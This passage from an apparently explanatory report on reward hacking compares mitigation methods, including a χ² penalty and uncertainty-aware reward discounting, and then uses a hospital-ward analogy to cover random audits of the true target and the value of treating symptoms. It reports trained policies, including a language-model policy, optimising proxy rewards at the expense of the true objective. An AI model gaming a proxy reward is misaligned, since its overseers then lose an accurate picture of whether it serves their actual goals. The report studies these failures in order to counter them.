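Preparing for the worst case reduced the true improvement by 25% in traffic, 27% in the tomato garden and 35% with the language model. It caused no reduction in the other two environments. In the pandemic simulation, the policy with the χ² penalty did worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition. Most of the improvement there came from better training the network that estimates how far the policy has moved. With that change alone, the older method scored 1.2.

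The worst-case figures are much better with the new method, but all of them are still negative. None of these policies was guaranteed to beat the reference policy. The figures also leave out any behaviour that the reference policy never showed. For that behaviour, the correlation sets no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

Someone also has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. In the traffic simulation, they trained one policy for r = 0.3 and another for r = 0.9. The policy trained for 0.3 had the better worst case even when they evaluated both at 0.9. In theory, a policy trained for 0.9 should do best there, so the training probably didn't find the best policy. Researchers could estimate r by measuring the target in a random sample of cases under the reference policy.

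In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) instead reduces the reward wherever several learned estimates disagree or human judges give different scores. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, although the human judges were simulated. The method assumes that more disagreement means a less accurate reward. But every doctor on the ward who sees a normal temperature chart might wrongly agree that the patient is well.

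### Auditing the target

All these limits depend on assumptions about actions or proxies, so the ward also needs to check what happens to patients. It can measure the target in a random sample of patients, without using the results to train or score the system.

A fairly small audit can expose a large error, such as the ward's prediction that harm would fall by 1 when it falls by only 0.25. If the ward measures harm in 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.28 either side of the estimate, so a typical interval would be −0.03 to 0.53. That rules out the predicted benefit, but it includes zero, so the ward would need a larger sample to show any benefit.

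An audit becomes less reliable when people use it to choose between systems. Suppose the ward tests 20 equally good versions, each with its own sample of this size, and adopts the one with the best result. By chance alone, the winner will on average appear to lower harm by about 0.26 more than it does, which is as large as the true benefit. Testing the winner on a fresh sample would correct this.

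An audit has the same drawbacks as any other trial, and its result may arrive too late to help the first patients. The ward can limit the damage by introducing a new policy gradually and returning to the old one if harm doesn't fall.

### When the symptom is worth treating

Pain, itching and breathlessness are bad in themselves, whatever causes them. Relieving them can therefore be part of the target, and a rule against treating symptoms would sometimes be cruel.

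The constructed example can include this. Suppose each unit of the symptom adds c units of suffering, and ignore measurement error. With the original rising costs, the designers want to minimise:

(U − x) + c × (U − x − z) + 2x² + z²/2

The best amounts are x = (1 + c)/4 units of disease treatment and z = c units of symptom treatment. If c is 0.5, these are 0.375 and 0.5. A system that minimises only the reading and its costs gives patients too little disease treatment (0.25 units) and too much symptom treatment (1 unit).

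Patients also lose c²/2 if the symptom treatment is banned. When c is 0.5, this loss is 0.125, slightly less than the 0.156 they lose when the system optimises the reading alone. When c is above about 0.54, the ban is worse. The best policy gives suffering and disease separate weights in the score, so that relief counts for exactly what it is worth to the patient.

Some effects of a disease are what make it dangerous. Cholera kills mainly through dehydration, and replacing the lost water and salts saves most patients without killing the bacteria. Dehydration isn't a symptom in this report's narrow sense, because it is a step between the infection and death, but a rule that allowed doctors to treat only the infection would exclude the most important treatment. When a disease has no cure, doctors may only be able to relieve its symptoms.

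Treating a symptom makes it less useful as evidence of its cause, so a ward that gives paracetamol should use a blood test rather than the thermometer to decide when to stop the antibiotics.
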